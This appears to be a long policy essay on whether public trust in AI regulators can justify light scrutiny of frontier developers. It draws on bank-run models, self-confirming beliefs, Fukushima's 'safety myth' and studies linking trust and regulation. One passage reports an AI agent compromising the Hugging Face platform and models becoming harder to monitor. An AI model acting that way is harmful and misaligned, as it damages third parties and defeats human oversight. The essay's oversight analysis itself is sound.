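# Whether public trust in AI regulators can justify itself, and with it light scrutiny of frontier developers

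## Who checks frontier AI developers, and what it means to trust them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Several governments now run bodies that check these companies or test their models, and a few private organisations do similar work by agreement with the developers. Hardly anyone else can judge whether a model is safe, so voters and the politicians who set the government bodies' budgets rely on what the checkers and the companies tell them.

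Some beliefs come true because people act on them. A bank stays sound while its depositors believe it is sound, because they leave their money in it. Trust in AI oversight might conceivably work the same way. If the public trusts the people who check AI, light scrutiny (few costly checks on developers and their models) might be the best policy, and it might in turn leave that trust intact.

Suppose a regulator spends three weeks with a new model and announces that it is safe, and the public believes the announcement. Months later, the regulator asks for forty more inspectors. The legislature refuses because the last model caused no trouble, voters are calm, and the money has other uses. Perhaps the legislators are right and the extra inspectors would have found nothing. But the regulator will look less closely at the next model than it could have, and voters will have no way to tell its next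 announcement from the last one.

Parts of this case already exist. The European Commission has proposed 38 more posts for its AI Office to handle new enforcement work, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in 2025 described the government's testing centre as a place to ask "Is this a safe model?" and added that "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

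### The chain of reliance

Voters depend on several parties to check a frontier AI model. The public relies on the legislature to set up and fund oversight. The legislature relies on a regulator or a government testing institute, which relies in part on outside auditors. The auditors need the developer to give them access, and the developer relies on its own tests of the model.

Members of the public see the product, the news and whatever the other parties choose to publish. People who use a chatbot every day learn a lot about whether it is useful, but almost nothing about whether it could help someone break into a power company. They could learn some of this from published test results, but they can't count on them being published. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it as of 10 September, according to CBS News'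 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Legislators can do somewhat better because they can question officials and withhold money, but they still see mainly what officials bring them. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press wire story, Congress began asking in August why the US testing centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain systems performed. Members of Congress could see that the reports had stopped, but not what they would have contained.

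A regulator with legal powers can read internal documents and, in the EU, obtain access to the model itself, but much of what it reads is the developer's own account. The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complain that the most demanding duties in the EU's AI Act rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for instance on how much computing power a developer used or how a model did in its evaluations. Confirming a test result means running the test again, which requires access to the model, suitable hardware and people who know how to get the most out of the model.

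Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) lists many things an outside auditor could examine, including the model's behaviour under test, its internal workings, the training data and computing power that went into it, the plan for who will get access and with what tools, and the company's security and governance. Apollo is an auditing organisation, so it has an interest in a long list. Unless a law provides otherwise, the auditor needs the developer's consent to examine any of these. An auditor who gets only the finished model can report that it did nothing dangerous in the tests, which is weaker than reporting that it cannot do anything dangerous. Apollo itself names false confidence as a risk of auditing and says that behavioural tests do not guarantee safety. Where the developer pays the auditor, the auditor also has a conflict of interest.

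The developer sees the most because it holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), the training records, the logs of use inside the company and the results of tests that outsiders never hear about. Even so, developers are sometimes surprised. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development, in what OpenAI described as an unprecedented security incident, Soares reported. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent incidents and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk. So the developer, too, relies on an expectation that a model it has watched in some situations will behave in others.

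A long chain of checkers can look safer than it is. Suppose three checkers each have a 70% chance of catching a serious flaw. If they work independently, all three miss it in about 3% of cases (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the regulator accepts the auditor's report and the auditor accepts the developer's figures, only the developer has checked for the flaw, and it gets through 30% of the time. In arguing for multiple audits, Apollo Research makes the related point that methods of reducing risk help most when their failures are uncorrelated. A voter who reads that a developer, an auditor and a regulator all consider a model safe cannot tell whether they checked it independently.

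### Who may demand what at the end of 2026

The EU has the strongest powers on paper. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can request information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (European Commission, AI Act service desk). Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A package of amendments has postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office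 Actually Have?* noted, while the package was still under negotiation, that it would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

The European Commission calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that its AI Office sent formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after the powers began, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler's firm represents such providers, and he describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

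How much the Office can verify depends partly on how many people it has. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Lawfare cites a recommendation by the advocacy group Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. Pour Demain also co-wrote the open letter calling for full enforcement, so its estimate is not neutral. Still, 72 people across two teams is a small staff to read every large developer's files, let alone rerun their tests.

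The US federal government, by contrast, relies on developers' consent. Its testing centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. The centre's role, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name follows President Trump's order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced in September. The centre has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. It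 remains active, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for evaluating how much AI increases what its users can do.

A second set of federal checks involves the intelligence agencies. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) provides for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may, but need not, give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order disclaims any authority for compulsory licensing. Mingyan Liu objected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both sets the standard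 and judges models by it, with no qualified outsider able to catch a mistake. There is an obvious reason to keep cyberattack methods secret, but the secrecy means that the public can only accept or reject the result without checking it.

Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) have also made promises of their own, in a White House accord they signed on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's board. The accord is voluntary, and ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

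Two states have passed laws on frontier AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to a state office, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and later amended, imposes similar duties with a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Under the amended text, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws make developers disclose more, but neither gives state inspectors a right to test a model before its release.

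The UK AI Security Institute tests models, some of them before release, but only by agreement with the developers, and it has no statutory right of access. Its American counterpart has about one-eighth of its budget, according to ABC News, which implies that the British institute gets something like $80 million a year. Private testers such as METR, a Californian non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, also need developers' agreement for any access beyond an ordinary customer's. Apollo Research argued in 2023 that auditors' recommendations would need regulatory authority behind them to improve safety. The EU comes nearest to supplying that authority. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and how independent outside evaluators should be, and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI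 models*.

### Trust, trustworthiness and use

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that what matters is whether people place trust well, and criticised the habit of treating low public trust as the problem to solve. An institution is trustworthy if it is competent and honest in the matter at hand. Everybody may distrust such an institution, and people may trust one that is incompetent or dishonest. In the case of the regulator and the forty inspectors, the public's belief shows that people trust the regulator, but not whether three weeks of testing were enough. O'Neill did not advocate ever more checking, however, because she thought that heavy regimes of targets and audits could distort the work they were supposed to make accountable.

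Bratspies's *Regulatory Trust* applied the idea to agencies that must decide before the science is settled. It identified expertise, stewardship and transparency as the components of trust in these agencies. Expertise and stewardship are close to what O'Neill means by trustworthiness. Transparency lets outsiders check whether an agency has the other two. Drawing on the sociologists Bernard Barber and Niklas Luhmann, Bratspies argues that people should want to trust regulators because a society organised around distrust would need constant monitoring and would exhaust itself, though she leaves room for healthy scepticism.

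Using a product is also different from trusting it. An accountant may use an AI model all day because her employer insists, but check every figure it produces. Her neighbour may have full confidence in the regulator but no interest in chatbots. Measuring trust by counting users would misclassify them both. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) object that earlier mathematical models of AI governance treated the decision to adopt a system as trust. They instead define trust as monitoring someone less often when monitoring is costly.

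Their model shows how the two come apart. A user deals with a developer for r rounds. A safe product is worth b to the user in each round, and each check costs ε. A user who always checks a safe developer earns b − ε per round, and one who never checks earns b. A third kind of user checks for the first θ rounds and, having seen nothing wrong, checks afterwards only with probability p. The average cost of checking per round is then

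ε × [θ + (r − θ) × p] / r

With 100 rounds, a trial period of 10 and a 10% chance of checking in each later round, the user makes 19 checks on average, while the constant checker makes 100. All three use the product in every round, so adoption is identical even though their trust differs a great deal.

Throughout the chain, trust means relying on someone while checking them less than one otherwise would. Counting inspectors or rerun tests gives a rough measure of how much checking happens, but light scrutiny is evidence of trust only if the people concerned could check more and would do so if they had doubts. A citizen who never looks at a classified benchmark is not showing trust, because she has no choice. A legislature that refuses to pay for inspectors may be trying to save money or please the industry.

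### Equilibrium, and why there may be more than one

Whether trust and light scrutiny can sustain each other depends on whether they form an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour, given what the others do. In the standard example, everyone drives on the right, and a driver who switches to the left will soon crash. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium for the same reason. Driving therefore has multiple equilibria, and even with identical cars and roads, which one occurs depends on what drivers expect of one another.

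If a share q of oncoming drivers keep right, a driver who keeps right risks a collision with 1 − q of them, and one who keeps left risks a collision with q. Keeping right is therefore safer whenever q is more than one half. If drivers expect q to be above one half, more of them keep right, which confirms the expectation, and the same happens on the left if they expect it to be below one half. To move from one equilibrium to the other, everybody has to change their expectations at once, as drivers in Sweden did when the country switched sides of the road one morning in September 1967.

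Light scrutiny is an equilibrium only if voters would gain nothing by looking harder and the legislature would gain nothing by paying for more inspectors. The regulator must also have no reason to let its standards slip, and the developer must not be able to profit from spending less on safety, even though few people are looking. Such an equilibrium is not necessarily good, since the few inspectors could be overseeing safe models or dangerous ones whose faults nobody has found yet. For public confidence to have the power that depositors' confidence has over a bank, it must affect which of these outcomes occurs. If a developer would take the same care whatever the public believed, the public's belief would not change the hazard, whether or not it was accurate.

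## Beliefs that make themselves true and beliefs that merely go unchecked

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the American sociologist Robert Merton describes an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is solvent, but a rumour spreads that it is not. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton uses the story to define a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that makes people behave in a new way that makes the belief true. He contrasts this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which have no effect on its orbit.

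Merton's definition covers only beliefs that start out false. But depositors' confidence in a sound bank works the same way, so it makes sense to call any belief self-fulfilling if it becomes true because people act on it.

Merton was mainly interested in race. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that they broke strikes. After the First World War many Black workers did break strikes, but the unionists misunderstood why. They did so largely because exclusion from the unions had left them few other ways into those jobs. Merton reports that the strikebreaking almost disappeared where unions later admitted Black workers.

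In a footnote, Merton also mentioned the reverse, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that it fails to come true. A driver who is sure that a junction is always empty may stop looking, which makes the junction dangerous. Confidence in a regulator might be either self-fulfilling or self-defeating.

### A bank with a hundred depositors

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) explains why a sensible depositor would run from a bank that she knew to be sound, which Merton did not. The bank in the model takes deposits that people can withdraw at any time and puts the money into projects that pay well only if nobody interrupts them. Some depositors will need their money early, but they don't know in advance whether they will be among them. Letting anyone withdraw on good terms helps depositors, but it also exposes the bank to a run.

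Suppose a bank has 100 depositors who have each put in 1, and none of them needs the money today. The bank's assets will be worth 110 next year if it holds them, but only 70 if it sells them today. It pays 1 to each person who withdraws today, in the order they queue, until it runs out of money. Next year it shares whatever is left among those who waited.

If everyone waits, each depositor gets 1.10. Anyone who withdraws gets only 1, so nobody gains by withdrawing, and calm is an equilibrium. If everyone else withdraws, the bank sells everything for 70 and pays the first 70 people in the queue. A depositor who joins the queue has a 70% chance of getting her money back, and one who waits gets nothing. Every depositor therefore does better by joining, so panic is an equilibrium too.

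Between these extremes, suppose that k other people withdraw. To pay them, the bank has to sell a fraction k/70 of its assets, and a depositor who waits receives

110 × (1 − k/70) / (100 − k)

| Others who withdraw today | What a depositor gets by waiting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.05 |
| 17 | 1.003 |
| 18 | 0.997 |
| 40 | 0.79 |
| 70 or more | 0 |

Waiting is the better choice as long as no more than 17 others withdraw. A depositor who expects 18 or more to withdraw should do the same, even if she has read the accounts and knows that every loan is good. According to Diamond and Dybvig, almost anything could cause expectations to shift, including a bad earnings report, a run on another bank or even sunspots.

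Both outcomes are possible because the bank owes its depositors 100 today but could raise only 70 by selling its assets. If it could sell them for 100 today, each person who withdrew would take only her own share, and those who waited would get 1.10 however many had withdrawn. So depositors' beliefs affect whether the bank survives only because early withdrawals destroy value. Confidence could not rescue a bank with bad assets either. If the assets were going to be worth only 95 next year, waiting would pay 0.95 even if everyone else waited, and each depositor would do better to withdraw her 1 today.

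The bank can protect itself by announcing that it will stop paying after 17 withdrawals. Depositors who wait then know that they will get at least 1.003, so they have no reason to run and the bank will probably never have to apply the rule. But the rule causes trouble if more than 17 people need their money. Deposit insurance avoids this problem because the government promises to pay everybody, and if depositors believe the promise, it may cost the government nothing. Merton noted that American banks suspended operations at an average rate of 2,276 a year in the four years around the 1929 crash, and 28 a year in the twelve years after Congress created federal deposit insurance. Insurance probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since Congress passed other banking laws at the time and many of the weakest banks had already gone.

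In Diamond and Dybvig's model, the bank's investments are safe. They point out that if managers could secretly choose riskier ones, deposit insurance might affect that choice, and they expected that some form of bank regulation would have to accompany the insurance. When insured depositors don't need to examine their bank, someone else has to examine it.

### Beliefs that survive because nobody tests them

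A woman drives to work through a tunnel every day because she believes the bridge would take fifty minutes. The tunnel takes forty, as she expects. The bridge would take only thirty, but she never uses it, so she never finds out. Her belief is self-confirming, meaning that it survives because acting on it produces no evidence against it. Unlike the depositors' panic, it does not make itself true, because her taking the tunnel does not slow the bridge.

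The economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the term "self-confirming equilibrium" in 1993. In one, each person does what is best given her beliefs, and her beliefs agree with everything she observes while doing it. But she can be wrong forever about what would happen if she acted differently, whereas people in an ordinary equilibrium are right about that too. For example, a commuter who wrongly believes that a bridge is slower than her usual route might try it once out of curiosity, but if she happened to hit a traffic jam, she might never try it again.

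Governments can get stuck in the same way. Thomas Sargent used a version of this idea in 1999 to explain the rise and fall of American inflation. Suppose a central bank keeps inflation at 6% because it believes that lowering it to zero would permanently raise unemployment from 5% to 8%. Workers and firms come to expect 6% inflation and build it into wages, and unemployment stays around 5%. In months when inflation is unexpectedly high, unemployment dips, which looks like evidence for the bank's belief. But if the bank lowered inflation for good, people would come to expect that too, and unemployment would return to 5%. The bank never finds this out because it never tries. Although its figures are correct and its forecasts come true, the country keeps 6% inflation without any lasting reduction in unemployment.

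A regulator that inspects lightly because it believes developers are careful is in much the same position. Its few inspectors find few flaws. The legislature takes this as good news and pays for the same number of inspectors the next year, who again find little. The legislators who refused to pay for forty more inspectors reasoned this way, but their own budget had limited how many flaws anyone could find.

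A regulator that inspects heavily can be wrong too, if it credits its inspections with preventing accidents that would never have happened. But it is in a better position to discover its mistake. It learns roughly how many flaws there are, and can work out how many of them a smaller staff would have missed. If the answer is hardly any, it can cut back with good reason. A regulator with a small staff cannot work out what a larger one would have found. (Even the heavy inspector's estimate fails if developers are careful only because they expect an inspection.)

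The two kinds of belief differ in whether they change the hazard or only the evidence about it. If depositors lose faith in a sound bank, the bank becomes more likely to fail. If the commuter changes her mind about the bridge, she finds out how fast it is, but the bridge stays the same. A frontier AI model that can help someone break into a power company has that ability whatever voters think of it. But how much care its developer takes may well depend on what voters and regulators believe, and researchers model trust and regulation to work out how. If public confidence keeps inspectors away without changing the hazard, it is self-confirming at best. It could also make developers less careful while keeping inspectors away, and the public would then become more wrong without noticing.

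### Three clean years

A clean record is stronger evidence of safety when the regulator has looked harder for problems. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer has a serious hidden flaw that has not yet caused visible harm. If the flaw exists, light scrutiny has a 5% chance of finding it in any one year, and heavy scrutiny has an 80% chance. Neither ever raises a false alarm. After three years, the regulator has found nothing.

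Imagine 1,000 such developers, of whom 500 have a flaw. Under light scrutiny, the regulator finds about 71 of the flaws in three years and misses 429. That leaves 929 developers with a clean record, of whom 500, or about 54%, are safe. Under heavy scrutiny, it finds 496 flaws and misses 4. That leaves 504 developers with a clean record, of whom 500, or about 99%, are safe.

In general, if scrutiny finds a flaw with probability d each year, the chance that a developer with n clean years is safe is

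1 / (1 + (1 − d)ⁿ)

| Clean years | Chance of safety, light scrutiny | Chance of safety, heavy scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 51% | 83% |
| 3 | 54% | 99% |
| 10 | 63% | over 99.9% |

One clean year under heavy scrutiny provides as much evidence as about 31 clean years under light scrutiny. A lightly inspected developer would need about 90 clean years to earn 99% confidence, but frontier developers replace their models within months.

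Voters see the three clean years but usually not the value of d. A voter who takes the regulator to be thorough will be 99% sure that the developer is safe, when the right figure may be 54%. If she thinks the regulator is equally likely to be thorough or lax, she should end up about 70% sure. She should also raise her estimate of the chance that the regulator is lax from 50% to about 65%, because a thorough one would have been more likely to find something.

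Accidents, like inspections, can reveal flaws. If a flaw also had a 20% chance each year of causing visible harm, three clean years under light scrutiny would mean a 69% chance of safety. With a 1% chance of visible harm each year, the figure would be 55%, barely higher than if flaws never caused visible harm. Ordinary experience is therefore a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, although it is a fair guide to the safety of kettles.

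The calculation treats each developer as flawed or safe from the start, regardless of anyone's confidence. In practice, developers would presumably fix the flaws the regulator found, so heavy scrutiny would make the industry safer as well as better understood. Heavy scrutiny would leave 4 hidden flaws among the 1,000 developers, compared with 429 under light scrutiny.

### Japan's nuclear "safety myth"

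On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The water flooded the emergency generators and cooling pumps, three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

Yukiya Amano, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote in his 2015 foreword to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* that people in Japan had widely assumed an accident of this size was "simply unthinkable". Plant operators accepted this assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. In a later summary of its findings, the IAEA (2016) added that all the parties "shared and mutually reinforced" the belief that the plants were safe.

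An independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament was harsher. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) concluded that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about the risk. In 2009, TEPCO was due to finish checking its plants against new earthquake standards, but it privately moved its own deadline to 2016. By the day of the accident it had made none of the required reinforcements to the three oldest reactors.

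The two accounts can be reconciled. An engineer can know that a large enough wave would wreck the plant and still think such a wave too unlikely to worry about, and the commission found that TEPCO had used a biased calculation to argue this. The public had no chance to disagree, because NISA neither disclosed nor kept records of its evaluations of the tsunami defences and its instructions to reconsider them. The regulator thus helped sustain the Japanese belief that the plants were safe, whereas the commuter's belief about the bridge lasts without anybody hiding anything from her.

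People would have learned little about the plant's safety from its own history. Suppose a tsunami large enough to flood the site comes once in 500 years on average. An unprotected plant would then have a 92% chance of getting through its first forty years without a flood, and from outside it would look much the same as a well-protected one. The commission also found that operators had habitually covered up small accidents, so the industry's history looked cleaner than it was.

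Assurances of absolute safety seem to have made improvements harder to admit to. The clearest evidence concerns a second government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, which began reviewing Japan's guidelines for nuclear disasters in 2006 to bring them up to new international standards. According to the National Diet of Japan, its members feared that residents who had repeatedly been told that nuclear power was safe would be alarmed to learn that they needed more protection. They also worried that the alarm would spread to a project then under way to use plutonium fuel. They failed to introduce the new standards in any substantial way, and were still revising the guidelines when the accident happened. The parliamentary investigators thought that NISA and its fellow regulators were similarly reluctant to write new safety rules because they had firmly committed themselves to the idea that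 the plants were safe.

TEPCO eventually described the same fear. In October 2012 its reform task force acknowledged that the company could have taken stronger measures before the tsunami, but had held back for fear of the political, economic and legal consequences, CBS News reported. The German broadcaster DW quotes the company's concern that new measures against severe accidents might suggest to nearby residents that the existing plants had a safety problem. Managers also feared that publishing their tsunami studies could lead to an immediate shutdown, according to The Register (2012). A company that needs to show remorse may exaggerate how much it understood at the time, but by making this admission TEPCO gave up its earlier defence that nobody could have prepared for the tsunami.

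TEPCO and NISA also had more ordinary motives. Reinforcing reactors costs money and interrupts their operation, and TEPCO worried that new rules would weaken its position in lawsuits. NISA was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The parliamentary investigators considered TEPCO's worries about operations and lawsuits "enough motivation" for it to fight new regulation, whatever it had told the public. On that view, the assurances of safety were mostly a convenience. But money does not explain the Nuclear Safety Commission's behaviour very well, because it owned no reactors and mainly avoided emergency planning, which is cheap compared with rebuilding a plant. The legal motive also depended partly on the assurances. If a company has called its plants absolutely safe, its opponents can cite a higher sea wall in court as an admission that they were not, which is harder to do against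 a company that has always called its plants imperfect.

So confidence in Japan's reactors seems to have been self-confirming for decades, but it was not self-fulfilling. It had no effect on the tsunami, and it weakened the defences. In the end it seems to have been close to Merton's suicidal prophecy, because people's certainty that the plants were safe helped make them unsafe.

The belief persisted despite warnings. Researchers had repeatedly pointed out that a tsunami could exceed the height assumed in the plant's design, and TEPCO responded with alternative studies and lobbying. Only the accident discredited the assurances. Even then, the parliamentary investigators had to use their legal powers to get documents from NISA after it had ignored several requests.

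Whether the belief has gone is disputed. Japan replaced its regulators with a more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority and rules that supporters call the strictest in the world. Suzuki (2026), in *Creating the "Shape of This Country"*, the conclusion to a ten-year review of the accident, argues that these rules have produced a new safety myth. He compares the rules to homework. The authority sets the tasks, the operators complete them, and the public assumes that a plant that passes is safe. Nobody is responsible for a danger that the authority did not think of. Executives told the reviewers that once a plant meets the requirements, neither the companies nor the authority sees much need to improve it.

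Suzuki's complaint matters for the earlier calculation, in which heavy scrutiny could find any flaw. Suppose that half of all serious flaws are of kinds the official checklist omits. After three clean years under heavy scrutiny, the chance of safety is then 66% instead of 99%. Further clean years cannot raise it above 67%, because stricter checks still find only the kinds of flaws on the list.

He proposes that the authority set goals, let the operators work out how to meet them, and discuss problems with them as they arise. Some of his evidence comes from people in the industry, who would benefit from more flexible rules. He concedes that operators can hardly ask for such changes in fully public meetings. Shunichi Tanaka, the authority's first chairman, insisted on open meetings because he feared that closed ones would make the public suspicious, as they would have had good reason to be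 after what NISA had kept from them.

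## How trust and light regulation can support each other

Regulators, companies and voters respond to one another's beliefs, unlike a physical hazard such as the sea off Fukushima, so trust among them can sometimes sustain itself. Economists have built several models of how this happens. In some, trust leads to less regulation, and in others to more.

### A regulator worth listening to

A hypothetical regulator publishes reports on which AI models are safe to use. Making the reports accurate costs it 4, for staff and computing power. It wants to prevent harm, and an accurate report prevents harm only among people who heed it, so the regulator values accuracy at 10 times the share of the public that heeds its reports. Inaccurate reports cost nothing and prevent no harm. People eventually learn whether the reports are accurate, and they heed only accurate ones.

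If everyone heeds the regulator's reports, making them accurate costs the regulator 4 and brings it a benefit of 10. It therefore keeps them accurate, which gives people good reason to go on heeding them. If nobody heeds the reports, accuracy would still cost 4 but bring no benefit, so the regulator spends nothing on it. The reports are then worthless, and people are right to ignore them. Both outcomes are equilibria, even though the regulator, the public and the costs are the same in each.

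The tipping point is 40%, where the benefit of accuracy, 10 × 0.4, just covers its cost of 4. If a scandal cuts the share of people who heed the reports from 90% to 45%, accuracy is still worth 4.5, so the regulator keeps paying for it and the lost readers gradually return. If the share falls to 35%, accuracy is worth only 3.5, so the regulator stops paying and its remaining readers leave too. If cheaper testing cut the cost of accuracy to 2, the regulator could recover from any share above 20%. If more capable models pushed the cost above 10, the regulator would stop paying for accuracy even if everyone heeded its reports.

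Trust in this regulator is self-fulfilling, like depositors' trust in a sound bank. But it pays for checking and does not replace it. The regulator spends 4 on checking when the public trusts it, and nothing when the public does not. If legislators took the public's trust as a reason to cut that spending, the reports would become inaccurate and people would stop heeding them. If people could not tell the difference, they would go on heeding reports that no longer protected them. (Three-party models of AI governance add a developer, whose behaviour also depends on the regulator's.)

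### Why trusting societies might regulate less

Trust can replace checking only if it reduces what needs checking. In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), the economists Aghion, Algan and colleagues set out a model in which it does, to explain why countries whose people distrust one another tend to regulate more, and why people who think their government is corrupt often want it to regulate more.

In their very large imaginary society, each person first becomes either civic or uncivic, which the economists attribute mainly to upbringing. Later, each can do routine work, which earns 0, or start a business, which earns between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. A civic person's business harms nobody, but an uncivic person's business harms everyone, for instance by polluting or selling dangerous goods. If all businesses were uncivic, each member of society would suffer harm of e, and if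 a quarter were, e/4. The economists assume that e is greater than 1, so an uncivic business always does more harm than it earns.

Next, people vote on whether to let anyone start a business or require an official's permission. Voters correctly anticipate α, the share of people who are civic, and the vote produces whichever policy is better for society as a whole given that share.

If they choose regulation, the officials come from the same population as everyone else and cannot tell civic applicants from uncivic ones. Civic officials turn everyone away because they fear the harm, while uncivic officials sell permission for a bribe. Civic applicants refuse to pay, and uncivic ones pay if their business will earn more than the bribe. A share 1 − b of uncivic applicants will therefore pay a bribe of b, which brings in an average of b × (1 − b) per uncivic applicant. This average is highest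 when b is 1/2, so half of the uncivic applicants who meet an uncivic official end up in business.

Without regulation, the average member of society gets

A = 1/2 + αε − (1 − α)e

The 1/2 is what an average business earns, and the last term is the harm from uncivic businesses. The symbol ε stands for a small extra profit that civic people make. With regulation, the average member gets

R = ½ × (1 − α)² × (3/4 − e)

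Here (1 − α)² is the chance that the applicant and the official are both uncivic. Half of those applicants can afford the bribe, and their businesses earn 3/4 on average. If e is 2 and ε is too small to matter, the results are as follows.

| Share of people who are civic | Average result without regulation | Average result with regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.50 | −0.63 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 |
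| 70% | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| 75% | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| 90% | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Voters choose regulation when less than about 73% of people are civic, and leave business alone when the share is higher. At that threshold, the two policies are equally good.

The vote in turn affects whether people want to be civic. Without regulation, civic and uncivic people earn the same and suffer the same harm, but civic people also get ε. Anyone who expects no regulation therefore does slightly better by becoming civic. With regulation, an uncivic person can expect to gain 1/4 × (1 − α) from taking bribes as an official, and 1/8 × (1 − α) from a business after paying a bribe. A civic person gets neither, so anyone who expects regulation does better by becoming uncivic.

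The society can thus settle into either of two stable outcomes, depending only on what its members expect at the start. In one, everybody is civic, nobody wants regulation, and each person gets 0.5. In the other, everybody is uncivic and gets −0.63 under corrupt officials. They have good reason to support regulation even so, because without the officials they would get −1.5.

In the good outcome, trust makes light regulation the best policy, and light regulation gives people no reason to stop being trustworthy. An argument for trusting AI regulators and scrutinizing developers lightly needs something very close to this. However, people in the good outcome trust one another, including those who run businesses. They don't need to trust officials, because the officials have nothing to do.

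### Evidence from 57 countries

Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries. They measured distrust by the share of people who told the World Values Survey that one needs to be very careful in dealing with others, and regulation by the number of steps needed to open a business legally. Distrust accounts for about a third of the variation between countries in this measure of regulation, but only about a tenth in how rigid their employment rules are. The correlation disappears among poor countries. The economists suggest that this is partly because several formerly communist countries had high distrust but little regulation, and had not yet reached an equilibrium.

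A correlation like this could arise if distrust caused regulation, if regulation caused distrust, or if something else caused both. Separating these would require something that changed a country's regulation without otherwise affecting its people's trust. The economists considered legal traditions, which colonial powers often imposed on other countries, but the colonists brought their attitudes as well as their laws. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulation and Economic Opportunity* (2021) points out that the economists therefore had to argue for causation in both directions without being able to test it directly.

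Trust and light regulation can support each other only if each affects the other. Pinotti (2012), in *Trust, Regulation and Market Failures*, argues that worries about how businesses behave lead to demands for regulation, more than the reverse. He also found that heavily regulated countries no longer had worse economic outcomes once he controlled for trust. On his view, trust may well lead a country to regulate lightly, but light regulation would do little to maintain that trust.

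The end of communism in Europe and central Asia provides some evidence about the other direction. Communist states had banned most private business, which left few entrepreneurs to cheat customers or bribe officials. In the model, lifting such a ban in a society with too few civic people increases corruption, and more parents then raise children who are willing to pay and take bribes. This is roughly what happened. In a 2006 survey, 81% of households in these countries said that corruption had increased since 1989. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose by about 12 percentage points more in the formerly communist countries than in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Distrust of companies and of other people also rose somewhat more, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

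So much changed in these countries at once that it is hard to blame the rise in distrust on the lifting of controls. The economists did check whether unemployment, growth and inequality could explain their related findings on attitudes to government. If their interpretation is right, it suggests that light regulation maintains trust where most people already behave well and damages it where they don't, which weakens the hope that light regulation will build trust.

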